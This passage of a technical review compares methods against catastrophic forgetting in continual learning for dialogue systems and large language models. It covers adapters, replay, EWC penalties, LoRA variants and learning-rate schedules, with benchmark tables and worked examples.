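The adapter method runs every input through the network once per adapter, or 37 times. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) left adapters out of their comparison in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Exemplar Selection in Task-oriented Dialogue System* because of the delay this causes. Mandivarapu (2025) responds in *COLA* that the passes can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

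Forgetting can still occur when the adapter is chosen, because a new adapter may give a lower perplexity on some old inputs than their own adapter does. Each added domain adds another adapter that could be chosen by mistake. The 95.4% may also overstate how well the method would work with real users. The four collections differ in style and place names as well as in topic, so the choice may rely partly on differences between collections that real users' inputs wouldn't show.

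### End-to-end results

All figures are percentages except BLEU, and each is the average over the five orders.

| Method | Intent accuracy | Joint goal accuracy | Slot errors | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.1 | 4.9 | 48.7 | 6.4 |
| Equal penalty | 3.7 | 3.8 | 55.7 | 5.4 |
| EWC | 4.0 | 5.2 | 58.2 | 5.1 |
| A-GEM | 34.0 | 6.4 | 62.1 | 4.5 |
| LAMOL | 7.5 | 4.6 | 66.1 | 3.0 |
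| Replay | 81.1 | 30.3 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Adapters | 90.5 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 16.8 |
| Joint training | 95.5 | 48.9 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

A model that handled the last domain perfectly and failed on all the others would average 1/37, or 2.7%. Plain fine-tuning averaged 4.1%, barely above that, so the model had forgotten almost everything about intents.

Adapters come close to joint training on intent recognition, and about half of their errors come from choosing the wrong adapter. Most intent names belong to a single domain, so a wrong choice nearly always produces a wrong intent. Wrong choices account for about 4.6 points of the 9.5% error rate. With the right adapter, the model named the intent correctly about 95% of the time. In state tracking, however, adapters trail joint training by 14 points, and wrong choices can explain only about two of those points.

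A-GEM had the same stored examples as replay but did far worse. It uses them only to block training steps that would raise the average loss on old examples. Replay trains on the old examples, so it can reverse forgetting that has already happened. Chen and colleagues, who got equally poor results from A-GEM and LAMOL, blame the sharp boundaries between dialogue domains, since both methods rely on the domains having something in common.

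LAMOL matched replay for the first 12 domains and then fell behind. Madotto and colleagues explain that writing examples gets harder as the number of domains grows. Each earlier domain also gets fewer examples. LAMOL usually writes 20% as many examples as the new domain has, so for a new domain with 1,000 examples, 36 earlier domains would get five or six each if they shared equally. The model also trained on examples it had written while learning most of the earlier domains, so mistakes probably build up from one domain to the next.

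### Why replay writes better replies than adapters

Replies generated with replay omitted 17.7% of the slot values they should have contained, compared with 31.8% for adapters. Madotto and colleagues conclude that reply generation benefits from transfer between domains. A reply has to repeat the values the booking system supplies, such as a name, a time and a price, and this task is much the same for trains as for cinemas. Replay trains a single set of weights on examples from all the domains, so training in one domain helps in the others. Each adapter starts from the original GPT-2 and is trained only on its own domain.

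Results from the separate reply-generation setting support this explanation. Plain fine-tuning had a slot error rate of 14.8%, about the same as the adapters' 14.4%, while replay reached 5.0% and joint training 2.8%. In the separate intent setting, however, plain fine-tuning had an accuracy of only 3.3%. Learning new intent names overwrites the old ones, but every domain gives the model more practice in copying values into a sentence.

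Wrong choices of adapter can't account for the whole 14-point gap. They affect 4.6% of end-to-end inputs, so they would add less than five points even if all the resulting replies omitted every value.

### How many examples are enough

Madotto and colleagues varied replay's memory size in the separate settings. The totals in this table are for state tracking and intent recognition, which use the same 147,254 training examples.

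| Stored per domain | Stored in total | Joint goal accuracy | Intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 370 | 26.6 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 1,850 | 39.4 | 76.4 |
| 100 | 3,700 | 43.1 | 81.5 |
| 500 | about 17,100 | 48.2 | 85.9 |
| All | 147,254 | 50.0 | 87.8 |
| Joint training | | 50.0 | 87.5 |

(The researchers put the total at 18,500 for 500 per domain, but six domains have fewer than 500 examples.)

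Storing ten examples per domain, only 0.25% of the data, raises joint goal accuracy by 21 points. Going from 10 to 50 examples adds another 13 points, and going from 100 to 500 adds five. Storing the remaining 130,000 examples adds less than two. A developer who may keep 12% of the old data can therefore get nearly all the benefit of joint training on state tracking.

The training time that replay adds depends on the size of the new domain. If travel comes last, replaying 50 examples from each of the 36 earlier domains adds 1,800 to its own 420, and training takes about five times as long. If flights comes last, the same 1,800 examples lengthen training by only 5%. Replay also changes GPT-2's original weights, whereas adapters leave them intact and let a developer switch off individual domains.

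### Why the penalties failed over a long sequence

EWC recovered 18% of the performance lost when Wu and colleagues added a single domain to a state tracker, but it had no measurable benefit over 37 domains. Chen and colleagues reran the 37-domain benchmark three times with GPT-2 and also found no benefit. Intent accuracy was 2.5% with EWC and 2.7% with plain fine-tuning.

One reason could be how the importances accumulate. Madotto and colleagues' formula penalises movement away from the weights reached after the previous domain. Huszár explained that one set of reference weights is enough if the importances are summed over all earlier domains, but the published formula contains no such sum. If the importances come only from the latest domain, the protection of earlier ones is soon lost.

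Weight a of the two-weight model shows how fast this happens. Its source loss is 5a², with an importance of 10. Suppose every later domain has the loss ½(a − 1)², with an importance of 1, and the penalty strength is 1.

| Later domains learned | Latest importance only: a | Source loss | Summed importances: a | Source loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
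| 4 | 0.89 | 3.93 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 4.98 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 36 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.78 | 3.06 |

When the penalty uses only the latest importances, the source domain is well protected for one further domain but almost lost after four. Summing the importances gives exactly the same a as joint training, but the source loss still climbs because 36 domains now pull a towards 1 and only the source pulls it towards 0. A real network could find a combination of many weights that suits all the domains, but the penalty discourages large changes to the weights.

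Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty gradually narrows the space in which the model can learn, so later domains suffer. That would fit summed importances, which grow with every domain. However, a model that had become too rigid would still remember its early domains, and one that kept just five of the 37 would average over 13%. The scores of 2.5% and 4.0% are well below that. In their learning curves, EWC reduces forgetting over the first few domains but then fails to retain them.

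The penalty may also have been too weak. Chen and colleagues set its strength to 0.001, and Madotto and colleagues searched no higher than 100, whereas ARPER's best base strength was 300,000. The right strength depends on how researchers compute the importances, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a stronger penalty might have worked better.

Even a well-tuned penalty would face a difficulty specific to this benchmark, which is that the model has to produce the right domain's intent names without a domain label. After thousands of training steps on hotel names, it may produce those whatever the user asks. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on distance didn't prevent this kind of suppression. A stored example from the old domain counters it directly by training the model to produce the old name again.

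### One network, pruned and masked

Geng, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning for Task-oriented Dialogue System with Iterative Network Pruning*, took a different route and packed several domains into one recurrent network. For each domain they did the following:

1. Train the network, then set the half of its newly trained weights closest to zero to exactly zero.
2. Retrain the remaining weights for up to five passes through the data, to recover from the cut, and then freeze them.
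3. Before the next domain, add hidden units if too few free weights are left.
4. For that domain, learn a mask with one bit per frozen weight, which switches off old weights that get in the way, while the free weights train as usual.

The number of hidden units for domain k is

H_k = H_{k−1} + 32 (0.5 − F_k) log(1 + N_k/50)

where F_k is the share of weights still free and N_k is the number of training batches. The second domain finds half the weights free, so the network doesn't grow. If the third finds a quarter free and has 100 batches, it gets about nine new units on top of the original 128. A mask costs one bit per weight, against the usual 32 for the weight itself.

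The tests covered seven domains from three collections, including calendar scheduling, navigation and weather queries in a car. Averaged over the seven, the network with masks scored 12.0 on BLEU and 45.8 on entity F1, which combines precision and recall for names, times and other entities in the replies. The same network with plain fine-tuning scored 6.1 and 30.3, and separate networks for each domain scored 10.5 and 41.5. The lead over separate networks suggests that the masks let domains reuse each other's weights. However, each domain has its own mask and decoder, so the system has to know the domain when it is used. Seven domains is also a short sequence.

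### Sharing weights between adapters

In *Balanced Meta Learning and Diverse Sampling for Lifelong Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), Xu, Yang and Xu applied masks to adapters on GPT-2. Several domains share an adapter, and each domain has a mask that picks the units it uses. The system adds a new adapter only when the old one is nearly full. While a domain learns its mask, the units that earlier domains use stay frozen.

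The second stage unfreezes these units and uses meta-learning. The model takes a trial step on the new domain, measures the resulting loss on new examples and stored old ones, and uses that loss to update the weights it had before the step. In domain t, the new examples count for 1/t of the loss and the old ones for the rest, so by the tenth domain the old examples count for 90%.

The two-weight model shows why a trial step helps. At (0, 0) the source gradient is zero, so ordinary replay moves a and b equally on its first step. A trial step of size 0.1 takes both weights to 0.1, where the source gradient is 1 for a and 0.01 for b, and the target gradient is −0.9 for both. The averages are 0.05 for a and −0.445 for b, so the real update barely changes a and moves b, as a good compromise requires.

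Xu and colleagues ran two shorter benchmarks end to end. One had 13 TaskMaster domains, with 2,000 training examples each and a total memory of 200 examples. The other had 16 tasks from Schema-Guided Dialogue, each combining two domains, and a memory of 50 examples.

| Method | TaskMaster: intent accuracy | Joint goal accuracy | Slot errors | Paired domains: intent accuracy | Joint goal accuracy | Slot errors |
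|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.1 | 30.5 | 47.3 | 28.2 | 3.5 | 25.4 |
| EWC | 10.6 | 31.5 | 41.0 | 28.3 | 3.5 | 25.3 |
| Replay | 77.3 | 46.9 | 37.6 | 55.2 | 5.5 | 18.9 |
| Separate adapters | 95.1 | 49.5 | 42.9 | 89.0 | 10.3 | 20.9 |
| Masks and meta-learning | 95.4 | 52.7 | 37.4 | 89.2 | 12.3 | 17.8 |

The combined method removes the adapters' disadvantage on slot errors and uses 16.7 million weights, compared with 24.3 and 30.0 million for separate adapters. Its backward transfer on joint goal accuracy is slightly positive, at 0.43 points, while separate adapters have zero by construction and replay has −14.7. Most of the gain over separate adapters depends on both stages. With randomly chosen stored examples, removing meta-learning lowers joint goal accuracy on TaskMaster from 52.3 to 48.2, and removing the masks as well lowers it to 44.7. All the methods ran in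 a single order of domains, so the smaller differences could depend on that order.

In their 2025 study, Zeng and colleagues kept a separate adapter for each domain but changed how its starting weights are set. A hypernetwork, a small network that produces weights for another, generates them from a vector representing the domain, and training then adjusts the adapter to that domain. The hypernetwork itself keeps training through all 37 domains. In the smallest version the vector is a single number, so every adapter starts from the same learned pattern, scaled up or down.

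On the full benchmark, with no domain label, this method reached 95.2% accuracy on intents, just under joint training's 95.5%. It used 46% of AdapterCL's parameters. Slot errors fell from 31.8% to 28.6%, but joint goal accuracy was 33.5%, slightly below the original adapters' 35.1%. A shared starting point therefore lets adapters use fewer parameters and recognise intents better, but it transfers little that helps with state tracking.

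*Sparse Adapter Fusion for Continual Learning in NLP* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, goes further by letting each layer of GPT-2 add a new adapter, reuse an old one or use none for a new domain. For a second domain, the starting probabilities are about 36% for no adapter, 35% for reuse and 30% for a new one. When domains share an adapter, the model generates examples of the old domains, as in LAMOL, and the adapter is trained on those along with the new data.

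The method scored an average of 44.6 on reply generation in 14 domains, compared with 44.0 for separate adapters, 38.4 for LAMOL, 18.2 for EWC, 15.7 for plain fine-tuning and 47.7 for joint training. It beats separate adapters by about half a point, so its main benefit is having fewer trainable weights, 14.9 million instead of 25.1 million. EWC's 2.5-point lead over plain fine-tuning is smaller than the roughly four-point variation between domain orders. The set-up follows earlier work that usually assumes the domain is known at test time, so these scores aren't comparable with those on the 37 domains.

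### Storing adapters in compressed form

Mandivarapu's COLA keeps one set of weights per domain but stores it more compactly. Each domain gets a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank change to GPT-2's weight matrices. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer, compresses the adapter's weights to a vector of 50 numbers. The system keeps only the vectors and the half of the autoencoder that expands them. To answer a user, it rebuilds all the adapters and uses the one with the lowest perplexity on the input. Autoencoder training stops when the rebuilt weights reach a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, because a worse match lowers accuracy.

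In the end-to-end setting, across all 37 domains, COLA scored 89.9% on intents and 34.9% on joint goal accuracy, with a slot error rate of 32.6%. These results are about the same as those of Madotto and colleagues' adapters, although Mandivarapu's results table omits the adapters and compares COLA with replay and the weaker methods.

The storage saving may not appear until there are many more domains. If the decoder expands 50 numbers to 100,000 in a single layer, it has about 5 million weights. Rank-4 LoRA on two 768 × 768 matrices in each of GPT-2's 12 layers takes about 147,000 weights per domain, or 5.5 million for all 37.

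### The best results so far

One of the leading methods on the full benchmark, end to end and without a domain label, is Chen and colleagues' replay, which keeps the 50 training examples per domain that most affect the loss on held-out data.

| Method | Intent accuracy | Joint goal accuracy | Slot errors | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, influential examples (Chen and colleagues) | 83.5 | 31.2 | 16.8 | 18.3 |
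| Separate adapters (Madotto and colleagues) | 90.5 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 16.8 |
| Compressed LoRA adapters (Mandivarapu) | 89.9 | 34.9 | 32.6 | 16.3 |
| Adapters with a shared start (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) | 95.2 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 17.9 |
| Joint training | 95.5 | 48.9 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Intent recognition is nearly solved, but no method comes within 13 points of joint training on state tracking, and the original 2020 adapters still score highest on that task. Replay is the best choice for generating replies. Its limit of 50 stored examples per domain is self-imposed, and storing 500 brought state tracking within two points of joint training when the model learned that task separately.

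All of these scores come from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and a larger model doesn't necessarily score higher. In the 2026 adapter study, the smallest GPT-2 scored 49.4 after learning ten reply-generation domains, while Llama3-8B, which has about 65 times as many weights, scored 36.4. Zeng and colleagues attribute Llama's lower score to the small amount of training data.

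## Large language models: forgetting under low-rank fine-tuning

Developers now usually build a dialogue system on a large pretrained model that can already hold a conversation, summarise a document and solve school maths problems. The source domain is then everything the model could do before fine-tuning. Companies that release models rarely publish the training data, so developers usually can't do joint training and have to use substitute data for replay.

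Training all the weights of a model that has billions of them is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA reduces forgetting, but a model tuned with it can still lose much of its earlier ability.

### What LoRA changes

A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

h = W₀x + BAx

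If W₀ is a d_out × d_in matrix, then A is r × d_in and B is d_out × r, where the rank r is a small number such as 8 or 16. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before A and B were added.

Training adjusts r × (d_in + d_out) numbers instead of d_in × d_out. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 16 means training 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16,777,216. The developer can add BA to W₀ after training, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

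A turns the input x into r numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output. Suppose r = 1, a layer receives (1, 0) for a line of film dialogue and (0.6, 0.8) for a support question, and training on support produces A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.5, −0.5). For the support question, Ax is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the output changes by (0.5, −0.5). For the film line, Ax is 0.6, so the output changes by (0.3, −0.3), although the training data contained no film lines. For an input at right angles to A, such as (0.8, −0.6), Ax is 0 and the output does not change.

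In a layer with 4,096-dimensional inputs, a rank-16 LoRA update responds to at most 16 input directions, determined by its matrix A, which limits interference. But film dialogue and support questions are both English conversation, so their inputs share many directions, and ordinary LoRA training doesn't keep A from responding to the ones film dialogue uses.

LoRA also limits the number of directions that change but not the size of the change. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) tracked the singular values of LoRA's update BA, which measure how strongly it acts in each direction. As they tuned the language model RoBERTa to judge how similar two sentences are, the largest singular value grew and accuracy on the pretraining text fell. Their method caps these values.

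They also prove a lower bound on the loss of old knowledge that grows with the singular values, under the same Gaussian approximation that EWC uses. The bound is weak because it assumes that every weight matters as little as the least important one. In the two-weight example, where fine-tuning moved both weights from 0 to 1, the bound on the source loss is only about 0.1, while the actual loss was 5.05.

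Forgetting builds up when one adapter learns several tasks in turn. In *AIMMerging*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single adapter for T5-large (770 million weights) on 15 language tasks. Its scores on the earlier tasks fell by 73 points on average, and its final average was 11.6, compared with 81.8 for joint training. EWC reached 45.1, and LoRA with replay of stored examples reached 70.9.

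A low learning rate doesn't prevent forgetting under LoRA when a model is trained on many domains in sequence. *GAIN* (2026) reports that at a rate of 0.0003, LoRA caused almost no forgetting on a single domain, but average forgetting, measured by perplexity, was 10.2% after eight domains. At a rate of 0.001, Mistral-7B's perplexity on the first domain fell to 31% below its starting value after training on that domain, then rose to 44% above it after all eight.

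### Customer-support skills learned in sequence

The closest experiment to the film and Ubuntu chatbot comes from Dialpad, which sells business phone and support software. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) tuned open chat models on one customer-support task and tested them on others. The domains in this experiment are tasks, not topics of conversation.

In the four tasks that use public data, the model names a customer's intent from a list of 27, answers a question from help-centre articles, summarises a chat, or replies to a user whose request may need a software tool. In the other four, which use transcripts of real calls to Dialpad's customers, it lists follow-up actions, summarises meetings, classifies a call's purpose, or classifies its outcome. The researchers scored the classification tasks by exact match and the rest by ROUGE-1, which measures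 how many words an answer shares with the reference.

Models tuned on a single task often failed on other tasks. After tuning on chatbot replies, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 49.0 to 18.1 on question answering and from 38.2 to 14.4 on chat summaries. Tuning did less damage when the tasks had similar outputs. After tuning on action lists, Qwen3.5-9B's score on meeting summaries rose slightly, from 52.4 to 57.1.

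The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the four public tasks one after another, in the order of the columns below. The averages for the two sequences are calculated from the published scores.

| Qwen3-8B | Intent | Question answering | Chat summaries | Chatbot replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 89.7 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 29.4 | 51.6 |
| One specialist per task | 99.5 | 39.6 | 53.0 | 42.3 | 58.6 |
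| Joint training | 97.7 | 39.8 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
| In sequence, all weights | 25.9 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 42.4 | 34.4 |
| In sequence, LoRA | 78.6 | 30.9 | 47.4 | 39.6 | 49.1 |

Intent recognition fell 74 points with full fine-tuning, from 99.5 to 25.9. With sequential LoRA it ended at 78.6, 19 points below the 97.8 scored by a LoRA specialist on intents. That was also below the 89.7 that the model scored before any tuning. After four rounds of LoRA, the model's average over the four tasks was lower than at the start.

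The question-answering results are weak evidence about forgetting, because tuning on that task alone lowered the model's score on it. The 200 training examples were simulated, while experts wrote the test questions, and the two sets differ in format and citation style.

LoRA did better on Dialpad's own tasks. With Qwen3.5-9B, the four-task average was 48.9 before tuning, 57.3 after sequential full fine-tuning, 64.6 after sequential LoRA and 69.6 after joint training. With the task order reversed, intent recognition, now last, scored 98.9 under full fine-tuning, while chatbot replies, now first, dropped to 27.4, slightly below the untuned model. A developer can protect the most important skill by training on it last, but performance on the others suffers.

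Every prompt in these tests states the task and the form of the answer, which effectively labels the domain. The film and Ubuntu chatbot received no such label, so forgetting in open conversation could be worse than these figures. The figures may also overstate forgetting, because exact match gives no credit for a sensible answer in the wrong form, and some of the lost points may come from a model answering in another task's format. A model trained to classify call outcomes, answering only with a category, scored below 5 on every task that required writing.

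That specialist's other skills were easy to bring back. Laskar and colleagues averaged its weights with the original ones:

θ = αθ_tuned + (1 − α)θ_original

| α | Call outcome | Action lists | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 49.8 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| 0.2 | 77.8 | 46.7 | 53.8 |
| 1 (specialist) | 84.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Moving a fifth of the way towards the specialist brought most of the gain on call outcomes, with almost no loss on the two writing tasks. At α = 0.5, averaging improved performance on other tasks for all five models tested. The 0.6-billion-weight model lost 9.6 points on its internal tasks, but models with at least 4 billion weights lost no more than 2.6. Merging several specialists into one model worked less well and didn't match joint training.

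Laskar and colleagues recommend joint training when a single model has to do everything and all the data are available. The study doesn't test replay or a weight penalty, and all its data are in English. Outsiders can't check the half of the study that uses Dialpad's transcripts.

### When the lost skill is conversation

Other experiments support the finding that narrow tuning damages chat models. *DACIP-RC* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct's average F1 score on classifying business conversations fell from 35.5 to 0.0 after the model was tuned only on meeting summaries.

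*Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures how much general chat ability a model loses. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a judge preferred the model's reply to GPT-4's, before and after training on three other tasks. Supervised training uses reference answers, as did all the fine-tuning described so far.

| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
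|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 41.6 | 41.6 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 23.5 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 35.2 |
| General knowledge questions | 11.6 | 41.2 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

Supervised training on the puzzle wiped out the chat score, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The training text is therefore already close to what the model would write, so training probably changes the weights less. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers automatically, which is easy for a puzzle but much harder for a support conversation.

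Training on conversation can damage other skills in turn. In *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026), LoRA tuning on UltraChat, a large set of general-purpose conversations, lowered a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by up to 16 points. The same data raised a similar-sized Falcon model's score by up to 11 points, so the result for one small model doesn't predict the result for another. Restricting LoRA to the attention layers protected both models best.

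Another option is to keep what the system learns about each domain separate. The booking assistant in *DarwinTOD* (2026), built on Qwen3-4B, adapts by evolving its dialogue strategies. It adapted to the seven MultiWOZ domains in alphabetical order and finished with a success rate of 90%. Performance on the early domains didn't drop when later ones were added, because the strategies for different domains rarely affected one another.

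### An EWC penalty on the LoRA weights

EWC needs a lot of computation and storage in a large model because it requires an importance value for every weight. Wan and Zhao (2026), in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization*, put the requirements for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, at 22 hours on one A800 graphics processor and 23 GB of storage, or roughly one four-byte number per weight.

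Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, avoid most of this cost by calculating importances only for the LoRA weights, which are about a hundredth as many. Their method, LaLoRA, works as follows:

1. Add A and B to the pretrained model, with B at zero so that the output doesn't change.
2. Run a few batches of source text through the model and square the gradient of the loss with respect to each LoRA weight. The total for each weight is its importance F.
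3. Train on the target domain with a penalty for moving the important weights from their starting values A₀ and 0:

L = L_T + (λ/2) [ Σ F_A (A − A₀)² + Σ F_B B² ]

The penalty on the low-rank factor B is the EWC penalty, derived from a Laplace approximation and applied to the model before it has learned anything new. Keeping B near zero keeps the model near its pretrained state.

With these starting values, the penalty can act only on B. The gradient for A includes B as a factor, and B is zero, so every importance in F_A is zero. The importances for B depend on the random A₀ and become less accurate as training changes A. The method may therefore estimate importance less accurately than its derivation suggests.

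In the main experiment, on Llama-3.2-3B, Sliwa and colleagues used three public tests of common sense and science knowledge (WinoGrande, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag) as a stand-in for the original training data. A single batch from each was enough. They then tuned the model at rank 16 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Source accuracy is the average score on the three stand-in tests, and target accuracy is the score on GSM8K. Each figure is a mean over three runs. Where a method has two rows, they differ in the strength of the penalty.

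| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, strong penalty | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, weaker penalty | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty, strong | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal penalty, weaker | 63.3% | 24.8% |

The strong LaLoRA penalty kept four more points of source accuracy than plain LoRA. It lowered maths accuracy by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (1.7). A penalty applied equally to all weights could keep slightly more source accuracy, but it lowered maths accuracy by 6.4 points. At weaker settings the two penalties performed alike, so knowing which weights matter helped mainly when the penalty was strong.

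Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance on the same three tests they used to measure forgetting, so the penalty protected exactly the skills they later checked. They partly address this problem with runs that estimated importance on only one test. Using WinoGrande or ARC alone still reduced forgetting on all three, although using all three worked best. They also suggest that companies publish importances with a model's weights, so that nobody would need stand-in data to estimate them.

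Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model still takes turns sensibly, remembers what a user said or keeps a polite tone. A developer could estimate importances from sample conversations instead, but this experiment doesn't show whether a single batch would be enough to protect those skills.

### Why less forgetting can mean less learning

A low forgetting score can hide how little a model learned. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) shows how large this effect can be.

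Pandey trained BERT, an older language model that classifies text, on four tasks in turn. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). LoRA had rank 8, and the EWC figures are for the strongest of three penalties.

The published figures don't include average accuracy just after training on each task, but it can be calculated by adding three-quarters of the forgetting to the final accuracy. The factor is three-quarters because forgetting is averaged over the first three tasks and final accuracy over all four.

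| Method | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy | Accuracy just after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.9% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| EWC | 15.5% | 67.0% | 78.6% |
| LoRA | 0.6% | 59.5% | 60.0% |

The model trained with LoRA forgot almost nothing but finished with the lowest accuracy, so choosing a method by forgetting alone would select the least accurate model. The model trained with EWC learned each task about as well as with full fine-tuning, forgot somewhat less, and finished with the highest accuracy.

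LoRA may have learned almost nothing. RTE and SST-2 have roughly equal numbers of each answer, while in MRPC and CoLA more than two-thirds of the answers are "yes". A model that always gave the most common answer would therefore average about 60%, the same as LoRA. Pandey used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every method, a fifteenth of the rate that *GAIN* treats as cautious for LoRA.

A longer run fits this explanation. When Pandey added two more tasks, LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6%, but it lost about 36 points on MRPC, as much as a model would lose by switching from always answering "yes" to always answering "no".

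The LoRA and full fine-tuning figures come from the same five random seeds, while the strongest EWC setting has three runs with different seeds. A 15-point difference in forgetting is too large to blame on seeds, since the standard deviation is 1.4 points for both methods. EWC's 2.5-point lead over full fine-tuning in final accuracy is less certain. EWC did best with the strongest penalty tested, so an even stronger one might have reduced forgetting further.

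Pandey also froze different parts of BERT to find out why LoRA forgets so little:

| What could train | Share of weights frozen | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| The last two of 12 layers | 86.5% | 14.8% |
| The last layer | 93.0% | 13.2% |
| The last layer except its attention weights | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Only the final classifier | 99.5% | 3.1% |
| LoRA in all layers | 99.7% | 2.6% |

Training only the final classifier gave almost the same result as LoRA. Pandey concludes that the frozen weights account for most of the protection, and that the low-rank form of the update contributes less. Without the accuracies for each row, though, we can't tell a better-protected model from one that hardly trained.

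LoRA can lose most of its advantage over full fine-tuning in limiting forgetting when it is trained hard enough to learn the new task. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors and chose each method's settings by how well it learned them. LoRA scored 82.3% on questions about these facts, and full fine-tuning scored 83.5%. Scores on four general tests fell by an average of 7.4 points with LoRA and 9.6 points with full fine-tuning.

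### Smaller steps while the loss is high

Prashant and colleagues propose leaving the model and the loss function alone and changing only the learning rate. Their starting point is a limit on how much one training step can raise the loss on old data:

rise in old loss ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of new data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so a larger gradient can do more damage to old skills. The gradient comes from the gap between the model's probabilities and the right answers, and its size is at most a constant times √L. The first steps on a new domain therefore carry the greatest risk of forgetting, because the model predicts the new text badly and the loss is high.

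Their schedule, FINCH, keeps η√L roughly constant:

η = min( η_base / √(L + ε), η_max )

In practice, L is a running average over recent batches, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the cap η_max is 0.00005. With a base rate of 0.00001, a loss of 4 gives a rate of 0.000005, and a loss of 0.25 gives 0.00002. The rate reaches its cap when the loss falls to 0.04. Ordinary schedules do roughly the reverse, reaching their highest rate soon after the start and then lowering it.

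The table shows accuracy on the invented authors and the average change on four general tests, which cover common sense (two tests), general knowledge and instruction following.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | General tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small constant learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
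| Equal penalty | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Averaging with the original weights | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

With a small constant learning rate, the models forgot less but learned less than two-thirds as much. FINCH reduced forgetting without this drop in learning. Across six combinations of model and task, which also included chemistry questions and instructions in Galician, losses on the general tests totaled 61.9 points for full fine-tuning and 3.9 for FINCH, a 93% reduction.

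For a dialogue system, the most relevant of the general tests is IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Llama lost 21.7 points on it with full fine-tuning, 15.7 with LoRA and none with FINCH. FINCH did make Qwen's stated confidence in its answers a poorer guide to whether they were right, but by less than full fine-tuning did.

Averaging with the original weights did worse than no remedy in Prashant and colleagues' tests, although it helped in Laskar and colleagues'. This may be because Prashant and colleagues chose the settings that learned the new facts best, so the averaged models may have been trained much harder to make up for the averaging. The same rule would have favoured a weak equal penalty, and a stronger one might have preserved more.

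Prashant and colleagues prove only an upper bound on forgetting, and they don't claim that real forgetting follows it closely. The proof covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step. The evidence for the schedule is therefore the results in the table, which cover models of up to 8 billion weights learning facts, chemistry and a language. FINCH would be easy to try on support conversations because it needs no old data or extra weights.

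### Training a few memory slots

Even with LoRA, every input passes through the weights that training has changed. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to change only weights that most inputs don't use. They replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in the recurrent memory bank, but a word uses only the 128 slots whose keys match it best.

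That alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Some slots serve grammar or general knowledge and come into use for almost any text, so training all the slots that a new fact uses still damages old skills. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot i with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

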